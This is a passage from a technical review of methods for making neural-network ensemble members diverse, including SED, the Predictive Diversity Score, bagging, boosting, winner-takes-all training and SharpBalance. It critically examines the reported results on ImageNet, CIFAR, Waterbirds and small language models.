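| A2D | 5 | 36.6 / 44.3 | 37.8 / 45.2 | 39.3 / 45.1 |
| SED | 5 | 38.3 / 45.3 | 43.0 / 48.7 | 40.3 / 46.1 |
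| SED | 50 | 39.0 / 45.8 | 50.6 / 53.8 | 39.2 / 46.5 |

The best of 50 SED members scored 39.0% on ImageNet-A, about one point above a single ordinary model, while the members' averaged predictions scored 50.6%. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from averaging, not from any one member being much better at classifying these images.

An ensemble's average can be right even when every member is wrong. Suppose one member gives "teapot" a probability of 0.5, "sea lion" 0.4 and "otter" 0.1, and another gives "otter" 0.5, "sea lion" 0.4 and "teapot" 0.1. Both misclassify a photograph of a sea lion, but averaging their logits gives "sea lion" 0.47 and each of the other classes 0.26. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* documents many such corrections in a related setting, where the weights of a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version are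 averaged. This benefit requires the members' mistakes to be spread over different classes, but doesn't require any member to rely on a more robust cue.

Model soups average the members' weights, so they take no more compute to run than one network. If each member had only one trained linear layer on top of the shared backbone, a soup would give the same predictions as averaging the logits, because the logits would be a linear function of the weights. This no longer holds with two trained layers. Suppose two members compute the same output, but one sends the signal through its first hidden unit and the other through its second, both with weights of 1. Averaging their outputs leaves the output unchanged. Averaging their weights halves the signal going into each unit and halves it again on the way out, so each unit contributes 0.25 and the total is half the original output.

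SED's advantage over a single model on ImageNet-A was smaller for soups than for ordinary ensembles, falling from 5.1 points to 2.4 with five members and from 12.7 to 1.3 with 50. The soup of five DivDis members did slightly better than SED's on ImageNet-A but worse on ImageNet-R. These results support a modest benefit from diversification for soups at most, although Rubinstein and colleagues describe large benefits for both soups and ordinary ensembles.

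The improvement on corrupted images, by contrast, probably came from well-chosen training settings. On weak corruption, SED's five-member ensemble and its soup both scored 77.3%, and its best single member scored 77.2%, so averaging added almost nothing. The best of the five members trained with varied hyperparameters reached 77.4% without any disagreement loss.

### How much of the gain came from random pairing

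Rubinstein and colleagues also tried drawing more than two members per batch, including all five. Drawing all five removes the randomness and applies the disagreement loss to every pair. The third column below gives the share of batches on which each member trains, assuming that members outside the draw skip the label loss too, as they probably do.

| Members | Drawn per batch | Share of batches | Ordinary | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
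|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 85.3 | 42.4 | 48.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 85.2 | 41.4 | 47.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 85.2 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 85.1 | 37.6 | 44.9 |
| 50 | 2 | 4% | 83.7 | 50.1 | 54.0 |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 83.6 | 49.2 | 53.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 83.4 | 48.5 | 53.0 |

With all five members in every batch, SED scored 37.6% on ImageNet-A and 44.9% on ImageNet-R. A single model scored 37.9% and 44.7%, and the plain deep ensemble beat both. If disagreement on hard examples caused the gains, this version should have kept them, because random pairs give the same gradient on average. Instead, the gains shrank steadily as the members shared more of their batches, and disappeared when they shared all of them.

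Several of their other results fit the same explanation. The two-stage method, which also draws random pairs, scored 42.4% on ImageNet-A and 48.5% on ImageNet-R, about the same as SED. Training one layer per member instead of two also made little difference (42.3% and 48.2%). A2D with all pairs and unlabelled ImageNet-R images scored 37.8% and 45.2%, almost the same as SED with all pairs. Hard training examples therefore did about as well as this OOD data on ImageNet, but neither improved accuracy on these two test sets when every member trained on every batch.

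Rubinstein and colleagues tested the two baseline disagreement losses, A2D and DivDis, with ImageNet-A and with ImageNet-R as the unlabelled data. Three of the four combinations have identical accuracy, to one decimal place, on all five test sets. Either the disagreement loss barely affected these ensembles or the table contains a copying error. Benoit and colleagues, by contrast, found both methods highly sensitive to the unlabelled data. SED's lead over A2D and DivDis on ImageNet may therefore reflect weak baselines.

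This explanation could hold even though bagging, which is similar, made ordinary deep ensembles worse. The members of those ensembles had to learn everything from the reduced data, whereas SED's members start with a backbone that already recognises most objects. Missing some batches could therefore make their errors differ without making each member much less accurate.

The fall in ordinary accuracy with 50 members may not be due to each member training on so few batches. When Rubinstein and colleagues drew ten members per batch instead of two, which should have given each member five times as much training, ordinary accuracy fell from 83.7% to 83.4%. The larger ensemble may have used a stronger disagreement loss or other settings that lowered accuracy, but they do not report the settings for each row.

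Rubinstein and colleagues give no figures for the cases in which random pairing alone improved diversity and performance, though these would be the most informative in the paper. They also do not say which value of λ produced the accuracy results. A direct test would be to train ensembles with random pairs at λ = 0, which switches off the disagreement loss, and at several higher values, keeping every other setting the same. The disagreement loss may still contribute, but only in combination with random pairing, for example because the noisier updates push the members further apart.

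### Waterbirds and a smaller backbone

One experiment isolates the disagreement loss. Rubinstein and colleagues trained four-member ensembles on Waterbirds, the kind of bird dataset on which Lee and colleagues tested DivDis, and turned off SED's random pairing so that it could not influence the result. They again measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the ensemble did worst.

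| Method | Averaged predictions | Best member |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| A2D | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| DivDis | 78.3% | 87.2% |
| SED | 80.6% | 83.5% |

SED improved on standard training by 8.6 points using only the training set, whereas A2D and DivDis also trained their models to disagree on the validation set. SED's 2.3-point lead over them comes from a single comparison and could easily be chance, but even matching them without extra data is a good result.

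Waterbirds suits SED unusually well because the background is one strong misleading cue and the standard training set, unlike the version in the earlier DivDis experiment, includes a few birds on the wrong background. These birds can serve the same purpose as the rare cows on sand in the earlier example. ImageNet has no single cue of this kind, which may be why the same loss, applied to all pairs, had no effect there.

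Comparing the ensembles with their best members supports this reading. On Waterbirds, the best SED member beat the ensemble's average, as expected if some members rely on the bird and others dilute the average by relying on the background. Diversity there supplies better candidates, but someone still has to pick the right one. On ImageNet-A, the average beat every member. One dataset is weak evidence for a general method, however. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), which diversifies classifier heads in another way, covers nine datasets with shifts of this type.

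The other small test replaced DeiT-3B with ResNet18 and trained only the last layer of each of five members. SED still used random pairs, but its accuracy hardly differed from a deep ensemble's: 69.6% against 69.8% on ordinary images, 20.8% for both on ImageNet-R and 14.6% for both on strong corruption. ImageNet-A could not separate the two methods because its images were chosen to be hard for ResNets, and both ensembles scored below 1%. Random pairing is therefore not enough by itself to raise accuracy. Training a single layer cannot fully explain the lack of improvement, because SED kept its gains with one trained layer on DeiT-3B. The ResNet18 features may give the members too little to differ on.

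### A score that counts predicted classes

SED's other purpose is to detect OOD inputs. The usual ensemble score for this is the top probability in the averaged prediction, which Rubinstein and colleagues call BMA, for Bayesian model averaging. A low value marks an input as suspicious. Averaging hides whether the members disagree, however, so they propose the Predictive Diversity Score:

PDS = sum over classes c of the highest pᵢ(c) among the members

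Suppose three members classify a photograph as cow, camel or horse.

| | Cow | Camel | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Member 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Member 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Highest | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The PDS is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1, or 1.7. The averaged prediction gives "cow" 0.53. If all three members had made that averaged prediction themselves, BMA would still be 0.53, but the PDS would be 1, its lowest value. If each were certain of a different class, the PDS would be 3. It is thus a soft count of the classes that the members predict. (The formula in the paper also divides by the number of classes, which changes the scale but not the ranking of inputs.)

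PDS also measures how easily the members can be told apart. Suppose a member is picked at random, a class is drawn from its probabilities, and someone who knows all the members' predictions guesses which member the class came from. The best guess is the member that gives that class the highest probability, and it is right with probability exactly PDS / M. In the example this is 1.7 / 3, or 57%, compared with one in three if the members were identical.

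The score can only work if the members disagree. The five members of the deep ensemble predicted an average of 1.05 different top classes per image on ordinary ImageNet images, and only 1.2 to 1.3 on photographs of classes outside ImageNet. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) had already found that a disagreement score can make detection worse for an ordinary ensemble, because its members are not diverse enough.

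### Detecting unfamiliar images

Rubinstein and colleagues tested detection on corrupted images, 10,000 images from iNaturalist and 17,000 from OpenImages. The iNaturalist and OpenImages sets share no classes with ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for telling each set apart from ordinary ImageNet images, using five-member ensembles. Where the last column has two figures, the first is the ordinary accuracy of the ensemble that detected corruption, and the second is that of the ensemble that detected new classes.

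| Method | Score | Weak corruption | Strong corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | BMA | 0.619 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 0.911 | 85.5% |
| Varied hyperparameters | BMA | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 | 85.5% |
| SED | BMA | 0.641 | 0.845 | 0.960 | 0.915 | 85.1% / 77.5% |
| Deep ensemble | PDS | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.589 | 85.5% |
| Varied hyperparameters | PDS | 0.643 | 0.849 | 0.926 | 0.889 | 85.5% |
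| A2D | PDS | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 | 85.2% |
| SED | PDS | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 | 1.0% / 82.9% |

SED with PDS detected corrupted images best, with the highest AUROC on every set, but the ensemble classified only 1.0% of ordinary validation images correctly (last column). Guessing among the 1,000 classes would get 0.1%. Its five members predicted five different top classes on essentially every image, ordinary or corrupted. At most one of them could be right each time, so their average accuracy could not have been above 20%. The number of different classes predicted also could not separate corrupted images from ordinary ones. PDS could, because the members' probabilities overlapped slightly less on corrupted images, with an average PDS of 3.98 on ordinary images, 4.16 under weak corruption and 4.46 under strong corruption.

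Such an ensemble could still serve as a separate detector alongside a working classifier, but its score would not measure how uncertain the classifier's own predictions are.

The ensemble for new classes is more useful. Its accuracy is 82.9%, which is 2.6 points below the deep ensemble's. Its members predicted an average of 1.36 different classes per image on ordinary images, compared with 4.68 on iNaturalist and 4.11 on OpenImages. Compared with varied hyperparameters and the BMA score, it reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs of images from 3.1% to 2.3% on iNaturalist and from 7.7% to 5.9% on OpenImages. A2D with PDS came close to these results and had 85.2% accuracy, but it needed ImageNet-R images for training.

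Rubinstein and colleagues chose these ensembles by how well they detected the same OOD sets that appear in the table, so SED's reported AUROCs depend on OOD data even though its training doesn't. Someone without such data would have to set λ another way. In their experiments, both PDS and AUROC jumped once λ rose above roughly 0.1. If λ is too low, there is little disagreement for PDS to measure, and if it is too high, it can destroy the classifier.

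With ResNet18, SED's detection gains over a deep ensemble were small but consistent: from 0.869 to 0.879 on strong corruption, from 0.865 to 0.873 on iNaturalist and from 0.802 to 0.812 on OpenImages. (The paper's text gives 0.973 for SED on iNaturalist, which looks like a misprint.)

### Results that mix different ensembles

The paper's appendix lists accuracy and AUROC side by side, but one row for standard SED must combine results from at least three ensembles. It gives an ordinary accuracy of 85.3% and AUROCs of 0.681, 0.894, 0.977 and 0.941, which are exactly the AUROCs that the main results give for the ensembles with 1.0% and 82.9% accuracy. There is therefore no evidence that any single SED ensemble achieved both the accuracy and the detection performance in that row.

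The two-stage comparison has nearly the same row for SED. SED has the higher AUROC in that comparison, by 0.896 to 0.845 on strong corruption and 0.941 to 0.911 on OpenImages, while both methods appear to have about 85% accuracy. If the two-stage AUROCs do come from an accurate ensemble, some or all of SED's lead may be due to its detectors' loss of accuracy rather than a better choice of hard examples. The effect of ensemble size is unclear for similar reasons. Rubinstein and colleagues report that adding members slightly improves the detection of weak corruption, but in their pairing experiment the AUROC falls from 0.686 with 5 members to 0.600 with 50.

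The comparison of PDS with other uncertainty scores also mixes ensembles. PDS is best or tied for best on all four OOD sets, but its figures come from different ensembles than the BMA figures, which match those of the SED ensembles with 85.1% and 77.5% accuracy. Mutual information has an AUROC of only 0.586 on iNaturalist, against 0.977 for PDS, which is surprising because both scores measure disagreement. For the ensemble that detected new classes, the average PDS was 1.54 on ordinary images and 4.06 on iNaturalist. By the guessing argument above, the average mutual information would then have to be at most 0.42 on ordinary images and at least 0.87 on iNaturalist, which should give an AUROC far above 0.586. The mutual information figure probably comes from a different ensemble or a faulty calculation.

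*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that gap. It used PDS to shorten benchmarks for language models. It kept the 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions on which a pool of existing models disagreed most, then trained a simple predictor to estimate a new model's full score from its answers to them. The average error was 1.07 percentage points, against 1.81 with 100 random questions and the same type of predictor. Choosing questions by mutual information instead of PDS ranked the new models equally well, with a correlation of 0.987 between estimated and true rankings in both cases. The models came from many different developers and were trained without a disagreement loss, so the experiment supports PDS as a measure of disagreement but adds no evidence for SED's way of creating it.

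## Can weighting training examples differently for each model create useful diversity?

SED attaches its example weights to a disagreement loss. A simpler approach drops the disagreement loss and attaches weights to the label loss, with a different set of weights for each member. Member i then minimises

Lᵢ = average over n of [ wᵢₙ × (−log pᵢ(yₙ)) ]

where wᵢₙ is the weight that example n has for that member. Every member still learns the true labels, so nothing pushes it away from a correct answer on purpose.

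Weighting examples differently for each member may add little diversity. A weight scales the gradient of an example's label loss, but that gradient still vanishes as the member's probability for the correct class approaches 1. A network flexible enough to fit every example can therefore reach near-zero loss with the same predictions under any set of positive weights. The weights can still influence which well-fitting solution training finds, because they affect what the network learns first, and they matter more when the network cannot fit every example. A weight of zero removes the example from the member's training, which leaves the member free to predict anything there but means it learns nothing from the example.

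### Bagging and boosting

Bagging sets the weights at random for each ensemble member before training, by drawing training examples with replacement. For example, five draws from the images A to E might produce A, B, B, C and E, which gives the images weights of 1, 2, 1, 0 and 1.

AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, trains its members one after another and uses each member's mistakes to set the example weights for the next. In the two-class version, all five images start with a weight of 0.2. Suppose the first member misclassifies only D, so its weighted error ε is 0.2. Its vote in the final ensemble then has a weight of ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 0.69. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of D by e^0.69, which is 2, halves the other images' weights, and rescales all five to sum to 1.

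| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging, one member | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AdaBoost, first member | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AdaBoost, second member | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Under the new weights, the first member's error is exactly 50%, no better than guessing. A second member can have a lower error only if it correctly classifies some images that the first gets wrong.

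AdaBoost works well with small decision trees, which always misclassify some training examples. A large network may classify every training image correctly, which leaves AdaBoost with nothing to reweight. If the network instead misclassifies 50 of 50,000 images, AdaBoost gives those 50 half of the total weight, so each counts 999 times as much as a correctly classified image. Many of the 50 may be mislabelled or ambiguous.

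### Why resampling costs deep networks accuracy

In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) compared bagging with training each member from different random initial weights. The bagged members all started from the same weights. Ensembles had four members on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes) and five on ImageNet, where the members were one of two older image networks, CaffeNet or Network in Network. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the averaged predictions.

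| Data | Single network | Random starts | Bagging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

Random starts alone gave the highest accuracy every time, and adding bagging lowered it by 1.8 to 4.8 points. The paper's text describes every ensemble as better than its single network, but the bagged Network in Network ensemble was 3.9 points less accurate than its single network.

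Bagging could still have been worthwhile if it had made the members succeed on different images. To check this, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues measured oracle accuracy, the share of test images that at least one member classified correctly. This is a more generous measure than the oracle selection in the SED experiments, which picked one member for a whole test set. On CIFAR-10, oracle accuracy was 89.9% with both random starts and bagging. Switching from random starts to bagging lowered it from 78.6% to 75.5% on CIFAR-100, and from 73.6% to 67.8% on ImageNet with Network in Network.

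Resampling lowers accuracy mainly because it leaves out data. Each resample misses about 37% of the images, because the chance that N draws with replacement all miss a given image is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is close to 1/e for large N. The duplicates that take their place could also lower accuracy, so Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the set, without duplicates. These networks lost about as much accuracy as those trained on resamples.

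In the loss decomposition, bagging deep networks raises the average member loss by more than it raises diversity. Deep networks already get some diversity from random initialization, without giving up any training data. The trade-off is different for simple models with a convex loss, which need resampled data to differ at all.

### Boosting with a disagreement term

A gentler kind of boosting keeps every example in every round. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Diversity-Driven Ensemble for Deep Neural Networks*, combine it with two other techniques in a method called EDDE. One is a disagreement term, and the other is copying part of the previous member's weights to save training time. A new member's loss on one example is

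L = w × [ −log p(y) − γ‖p − P‖ ]

where p is the new member's list of class probabilities, P is the list from the ensemble of earlier members, ‖p − P‖ is the distance between them, and γ sets the strength of the disagreement term. EDDE is therefore a hybrid. Its weights favour learning the labels of hard examples, while its disagreement term rewards different predictions even where the earlier ensemble was right.

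After training a member, EDDE raises the weight of each example the member got wrong, multiplying it by e^(similarity + error). The similarity is 1 − ‖p − P‖/√2, and the error is the distance from p to the correct answer, also divided by √2. Both lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the new member gives the correct one a probability of 0.1, so the error is 0.9. If the earlier ensemble also gave it 0.1, the similarity is 1 and the example's weight is multiplied by e^1.9, or 6.7. If the earlier ensemble gave it 0.9, the similarity is 0.2 and the factor is 3.0, since the ensemble already classifies the example correctly. The weights restart from equal values each round, so before rescaling no example can count more than e², or 7.4, times as much as another. This limit avoids the extreme weights that AdaBoost assigns when mistakes are rare.

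EDDE reached 74.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a 32-layer image network and a total of 200 passes through the training data. Snapshot Ensemble, which saves copies of one network at intervals during a single long training run, came second at 72.2%. Bagging reached 71.4%, a version of AdaBoost 71.2% and a single network 69.1%. The comparison leaves out the most important baseline, an ordinary deep ensemble trained on all the data. The 200-pass limit also puts methods that train each member from scratch at a disadvantage. In bagging, for example, each member got only 50 passes.

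Zhang and colleagues then removed or changed parts of EDDE. Diversity in this table is the average distance between two members' predictions, scaled from 0 to 1.

| Version | Ensemble accuracy | Average member accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EDDE | 74.4% | 67.9% | 0.174 |
| No disagreement term | 73.9% | 68.0% | 0.168 |
| Copying all layers | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.163 |
| Copying no layers | 70.8% | 66.7% | 0.185 |

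Copying the lower layers added 3.6 points, and the disagreement term added 0.5. The most diverse version was the least accurate because its members had too little training. All of these versions used the example weights, so the weights' contribution is unknown. It is unlikely to be large, because the version that copied no layers scored slightly below bagging even with both the weights and the disagreement term, although its later members probably had fewer training passes each.

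### Letting only the best member learn

Winner-takes-all training goes further and gives most members a weight of zero on each example. All members make a prediction, but only the one with the lowest loss learns from the example. If four members have losses of 0.9, 1.2, 2.0 and 0.7, training updates the fourth. This amplifies early differences, since a member that starts out slightly better on trucks receives the truck images and becomes better still. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues adapted this idea, called multiple choice learning, to deep networks and generalised it so that the best k members learn from each example. With four members, k = 4 is an ordinary deep ensemble. These are their results on CIFAR-10.

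| Members that learn each example | Accuracy of single members | Averaged predictions | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19–27% | 28.4% | 93.1% |
| 2 | 27–56% | 75.2% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 41–70% | 79.8% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77% | 80.7% | 89.8% |

At k = 1 the members divided the ten classes almost completely among themselves, although the training loss has no explicit term for such a division. With two or three classes each, the four members should each be right about 25% of the time, and they were. Their accuracies add up to 98.0%, only slightly more than the 93.1% of images that at least one member got right, so two members were rarely right about the same image.

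Averaging such specialists fails because no member learns to recognise an image outside its own classes. Suppose the truck specialist gives a photograph of a truck a probability of 0.9 for "truck", and the other three give it a probability of 1 for "horse", "cat" and "ship" respectively. The averaged probability is 0.225 for "truck" and 0.25 for each wrong answer.

High oracle accuracy is also easier to reach than it seems. With ten classes, ten members that each always predicted a different class would reach 100% without using the images. When Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues divided the classes among four members at random, oracle accuracy averaged 91.8% over 100 trials and ranged from 87.6% to 94.7%. Most of the 93.1% therefore comes from dividing the classes at all rather than from finding a good division.

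On larger networks, winner-takes-all training from scratch did worse than an ordinary ensemble because each member learned from only a fraction of each batch, which made its updates noisy. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues worked around this by starting from a trained ensemble and combining the updates from five batches. On ImageNet with CaffeNet, 3,000 such updates at k = 1 raised oracle accuracy from 70.5% to 74.7% but lowered the accuracy of the averaged predictions from 60.3% to 55.2%. Starting from five identical copies of one network, the same training raised oracle accuracy from 56.9% to 72.7%, which is higher than the 70.5% that five random starts reached without it.

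Winner-takes-all training can thus create a lot of diversity, even where there was none, but averaging the models' predictions wastes this kind of diversity. Mixing its loss with the ordinary one gave a better balance on CIFAR-10, where averaging the predictions improved accuracy by about 1% over a standard ensemble.

### Assigning examples with limits

In winner-takes-all training, one member could in principle win every example and leave the others with nothing to learn. *Diverse Ensemble Evolution* (Zhou, Wang and Bilmes, 2018) prevents this by letting at most k members learn from each example and each member learn from at most p examples. At each stage of training, its method, DivE², searches for the assignment of examples to members that has the lowest total loss within these limits, then trains each member on its share. With k = 1 and no limit on examples per member, assigning examples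 by loss alone gives the same assignment as winner-takes-all training.

How examples are assigned depends on which limit is tighter. With 50,000 examples, ten members and k = 3, the limit on examples allows 150,000 assignments. If p is 10,000, the limit on members allows only 100,000, and each member gets the examples that are easiest for it. If p is 20,000, the limit on members allows 200,000, so every example can go to its three best members. DivE² moves gradually from the first regime to the second, so each member starts with easy examples, the reverse of boosting, and specialises later.

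Easy examples tend to resemble one another, and two members could be assigned nearly identical examples. Zhou and colleagues therefore add two rewards to the assignment problem, one for variety within each member's examples and one for variety in the combined examples of each pair of members. Both use submodular functions, in which an added example counts for less when the set already contains similar ones. Finding the best assignment exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in general, so DivE² uses a fast approximation.

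DivE² outperformed ensembles that rely on random starts or resampling on four benchmark datasets, under several ways of combining the predictions. After a few stages, every member was still poor on the full training set, but the ensemble reached reasonable accuracy if it selected suitable members for each input. Its results therefore depend heavily on this selection, as they do in winner-takes-all training.

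### Weighting rare values

*Uncertainty Voting Ensemble for Imbalanced Deep Regression* supplies one answer to that problem, and a clean test of example weights as well. In this work, Jiang, Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues (2023) predict numbers, such as a person's age from a photograph, in datasets where some values are rare. Their method, UVOTE, uses several heads on a shared network. Each head weights an example by

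w = (1 / f)^q

where f is the number of training examples with a similar target value. The exponent q is fixed in advance and runs from 0 for the first head to 1 for the last. If one age has 1,000 photographs and another has 10, a photograph of the rarer age counts the same as one of the common age at q = 0, 10 times as much at q = 0.5 and 100 times as much at q = 1. Each head also predicts its own uncertainty, and UVOTE uses the answer from the least uncertain head.

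The table gives the average error in years on two sets of photographs. "Rare" covers ages with fewer than 20 examples.

| Version | AgeDB, all | AgeDB, rare | IMDB-WIKI, all | IMDB-WIKI, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head, no weights | 7.05 | 11.80 | 7.57 | 25.67 |
| Several heads, no weights | 7.25 | 11.56 | 7.64 | 25.30 |
| Different weights, averaged | 6.81 | 8.89 | 7.34 | 21.30 |
| Different weights, least uncertain head | 6.82 | 7.80 | 7.36 | 20.96 |

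Several heads were no better overall than one without the weights. Several weighted heads reduced the error on rare ages by about a third on AgeDB and a sixth on IMDB-WIKI. Choosing the least uncertain head instead of averaging made almost no difference overall but helped with rare ages. However, the error on common ages in AgeDB rose slightly, from 6.24 years with one unweighted head to 6.55.

Weighting rare ages more heavily would produce part of this gain even in a single network. On AgeDB, a milder version of the same weighting, with an exponent of 0.5, cut a standard network's error on rare ages from 13.67 to 11.20 years. Unlike the members of a deep ensemble, the heads share nearly all their layers, so little besides the different example weights would make them differ.

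### Varying how members learn an example

Example weights change how much an example counts. SharpBalance, from Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-diversity tradeoff*, instead changes how a member learns it. The method builds on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network to have a low loss even after the worst small change to its weights:

minimise over θ: the maximum of L(θ + ε) over all changes ε of size at most ρ

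θ stands for the network's weights and ρ for the size of the change. Suppose two solutions both have a loss of 0.10, but the worst small change to the weights raises the loss to 0.50 for the first and 0.15 for the second. SAM favors the second solution because it is flatter, and flatter solutions are often more accurate on new data.

When Lu and colleagues increased ρ to find flatter minima, individual ensemble members became more accurate on corrupted images, but their predictions grew more alike and averaging them helped less. They found this on three datasets and with three measures of diversity.

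SharpBalance is designed to keep both benefits by applying SAM to different examples in each member. For every member, it ranks the training examples by the squared size of the loss gradient and marks the top k% as sharp. These are mostly hard examples, because the gradient is large when a prediction is far from the label. It then uses SAM to train each member on the examples marked as sharp for at least one other member, and ordinary training on the rest.

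On CIFAR-10 the best k was 40%, so each member applied SAM to between 40% and 80% of the training set, depending on how much the other two members' sharp examples overlapped. If the same examples were sharp for all three members, they would all train in the same way and the method would add no diversity.

Lu and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 100,000 training images. The table gives percentage accuracy on corrupted test images.

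| Test images | Corruption | Deep ensemble | Deep ensemble with SAM | SharpBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Weakest | 88.9 | 89.4 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Strongest | 58.6 | 58.8 | 60.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Weakest | 65.8 | 66.4 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Strongest | 34.2 | 34.8 | 36.2 |
| TinyImageNet | Weakest | 43.6 | 45.2 | 46.5 |
| TinyImageNet | Strongest | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.7 |

Averaged over five corruption strengths, SharpBalance beat the SAM ensemble by 1.0 points on CIFAR-10, 1.2 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on TinyImageNet. Lu and colleagues report that its advantage grows with corruption strength. This is true for the two CIFAR sets, but on TinyImageNet the advantage was smallest under the strongest corruption.

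They also trained an ensemble whose members used SAM with different values of ρ. On ordinary images, SharpBalance beat this ensemble by less than 0.2 points, with accuracies of 96.2% on CIFAR-10 and 79.8% on CIFAR-100. On corrupted images, SharpBalance led by 1.0 and 1.2 points respectively, and the varied-ρ ensemble did no better than one with a single ρ. Varying ρ between members is therefore not enough, and the choice of examples probably matters.

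It is still uncertain whether the other members' sharp examples are the right ones to train with SAM. The supporting theory covers a simpler case, in which each member trains only on a random subset of the data, with a squared-error loss and normally distributed inputs. A useful control would apply SAM to a random set of examples of the same size in each member. If that did equally well, ranking the examples would be unnecessary.

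### Tests on language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tested several weighting schemes on language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The models were small eight-layer transformers trained on BabiStories, a dataset of short, simple stories. Each ensemble averaged the predicted probabilities of six models, each trained for ten passes through the data. The out-of-distribution test used Simple English Wikipedia, which shares much of the stories' vocabulary but covers very different topics.

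An ordinary deep ensemble did better on Wikipedia than a single model three times as wide, although it was slightly worse on held-out stories. Random starts alone therefore produced some useful diversity, and Yunis tried to add more by training the members in sequence and weighting the tokens that earlier members found hard. At each training step, the method picks one earlier member at random and weights each token by

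w = 1 + γ(1 − q)

where q is the probability that the earlier member gave to the correct token. With γ = 1, a token has a weight of 1.1 if the earlier member gave it 0.9, and 1.9 if the earlier member gave it 0.1. The weights are then rescaled within each sequence. A second scheme replaces 1 − q with the entropy of the earlier member's prediction, so that it favours tokens about which that member was uncertain, whether or not it was right. Each scheme also has a version that gives the same extra weight to a fixed share of the hardest tokens in a sequence.

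Yunis also adapted negative correlation learning, which rewards the new member for moving away from the average of its own prediction and an earlier member's. One version measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence), another uses squared error, and a third uses only the probability of the correct token.

| Training method | Cross-entropy on Wikipedia |
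|---|---|
| Ordinary deep ensemble | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| Weighted by error | 7.66 ± 0.01 |
| Extra weight on the largest errors | 7.65 ± 0.02 |
| Weighted by entropy | 7.65 ± 0.03 |
| Extra weight on the highest entropies | 7.65 ± 0.02 |
| Negative correlation, Jensen-Shannon | 7.69 ± 0.02 |
| Negative correlation, squared error | 7.69 ± 0.01 |
| Negative correlation, correct token only | 7.66 ± 0.02 |

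Yunis trained with five random seeds and found no significant difference between any of these methods and the ordinary ensemble. All four weighting schemes came out slightly ahead, but by at most 0.03, which means the ensemble gave the correct token about 3% more probability. These are also the best results from a search over many settings, with γ between 0.01 and 10, and picking the best of many results tends to make a method look better than it is. Another comparison in the thesis indicates how large the noise is, because an evenly averaged ensemble scores 7.68 there, and apparently the same ensemble scored 7.65 in the table.

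All the ensembles predicted Wikipedia text poorly. A cross-entropy of 7.68 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 2,160 for the correct token. Models this small, trained only on stories, may have had few useful cues for different members to use. The result is therefore good evidence against these schemes in this setting, but weaker evidence about larger models. Making the members' internal features differ did no better here, though it helped on images.

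Part of Yunis's explanation is that hard tokens may be impossible to learn. After "the girl's name was", many names are reasonable, and extra weight won't make the right one predictable. Giving such tokens more weight can also make a member worse at predicting others.

Weighting by error also distorts the probabilities on ambiguous text. Suppose "dog" follows a phrase 80% of the time and "cat" 20%, and the earlier member predicts exactly that. With γ = 1, "dog" gets a weight of 1.2 and "cat" 1.8. Ignoring the rescaling, the new member's loss is lowest when it gives "dog" a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.8. The training labels are all true, but the weights make "cat" count as if it occurred more often. Entropy weights avoid this because they are the same for both words, but they did no better.

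Even when the hard tokens are learnable, giving them more weight may leave the task largely unchanged, because they already contribute most of the cross-entropy. Yunis compares them to support vectors, the few examples that determine the boundary in some older classifiers. If the hard tokens already determine what an ordinary ensemble member learns, a member trained with extra weight on them will learn much the same thing.

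Yunis points to two other problems with negative correlation learning. The method rewards a member for disagreeing with an earlier member even when the earlier one is right. Also, with tens of thousands of possible tokens, a member can look different by shifting probability among irrelevant ones. Considering only the correct token removes the second problem, but the improvement was within the noise.

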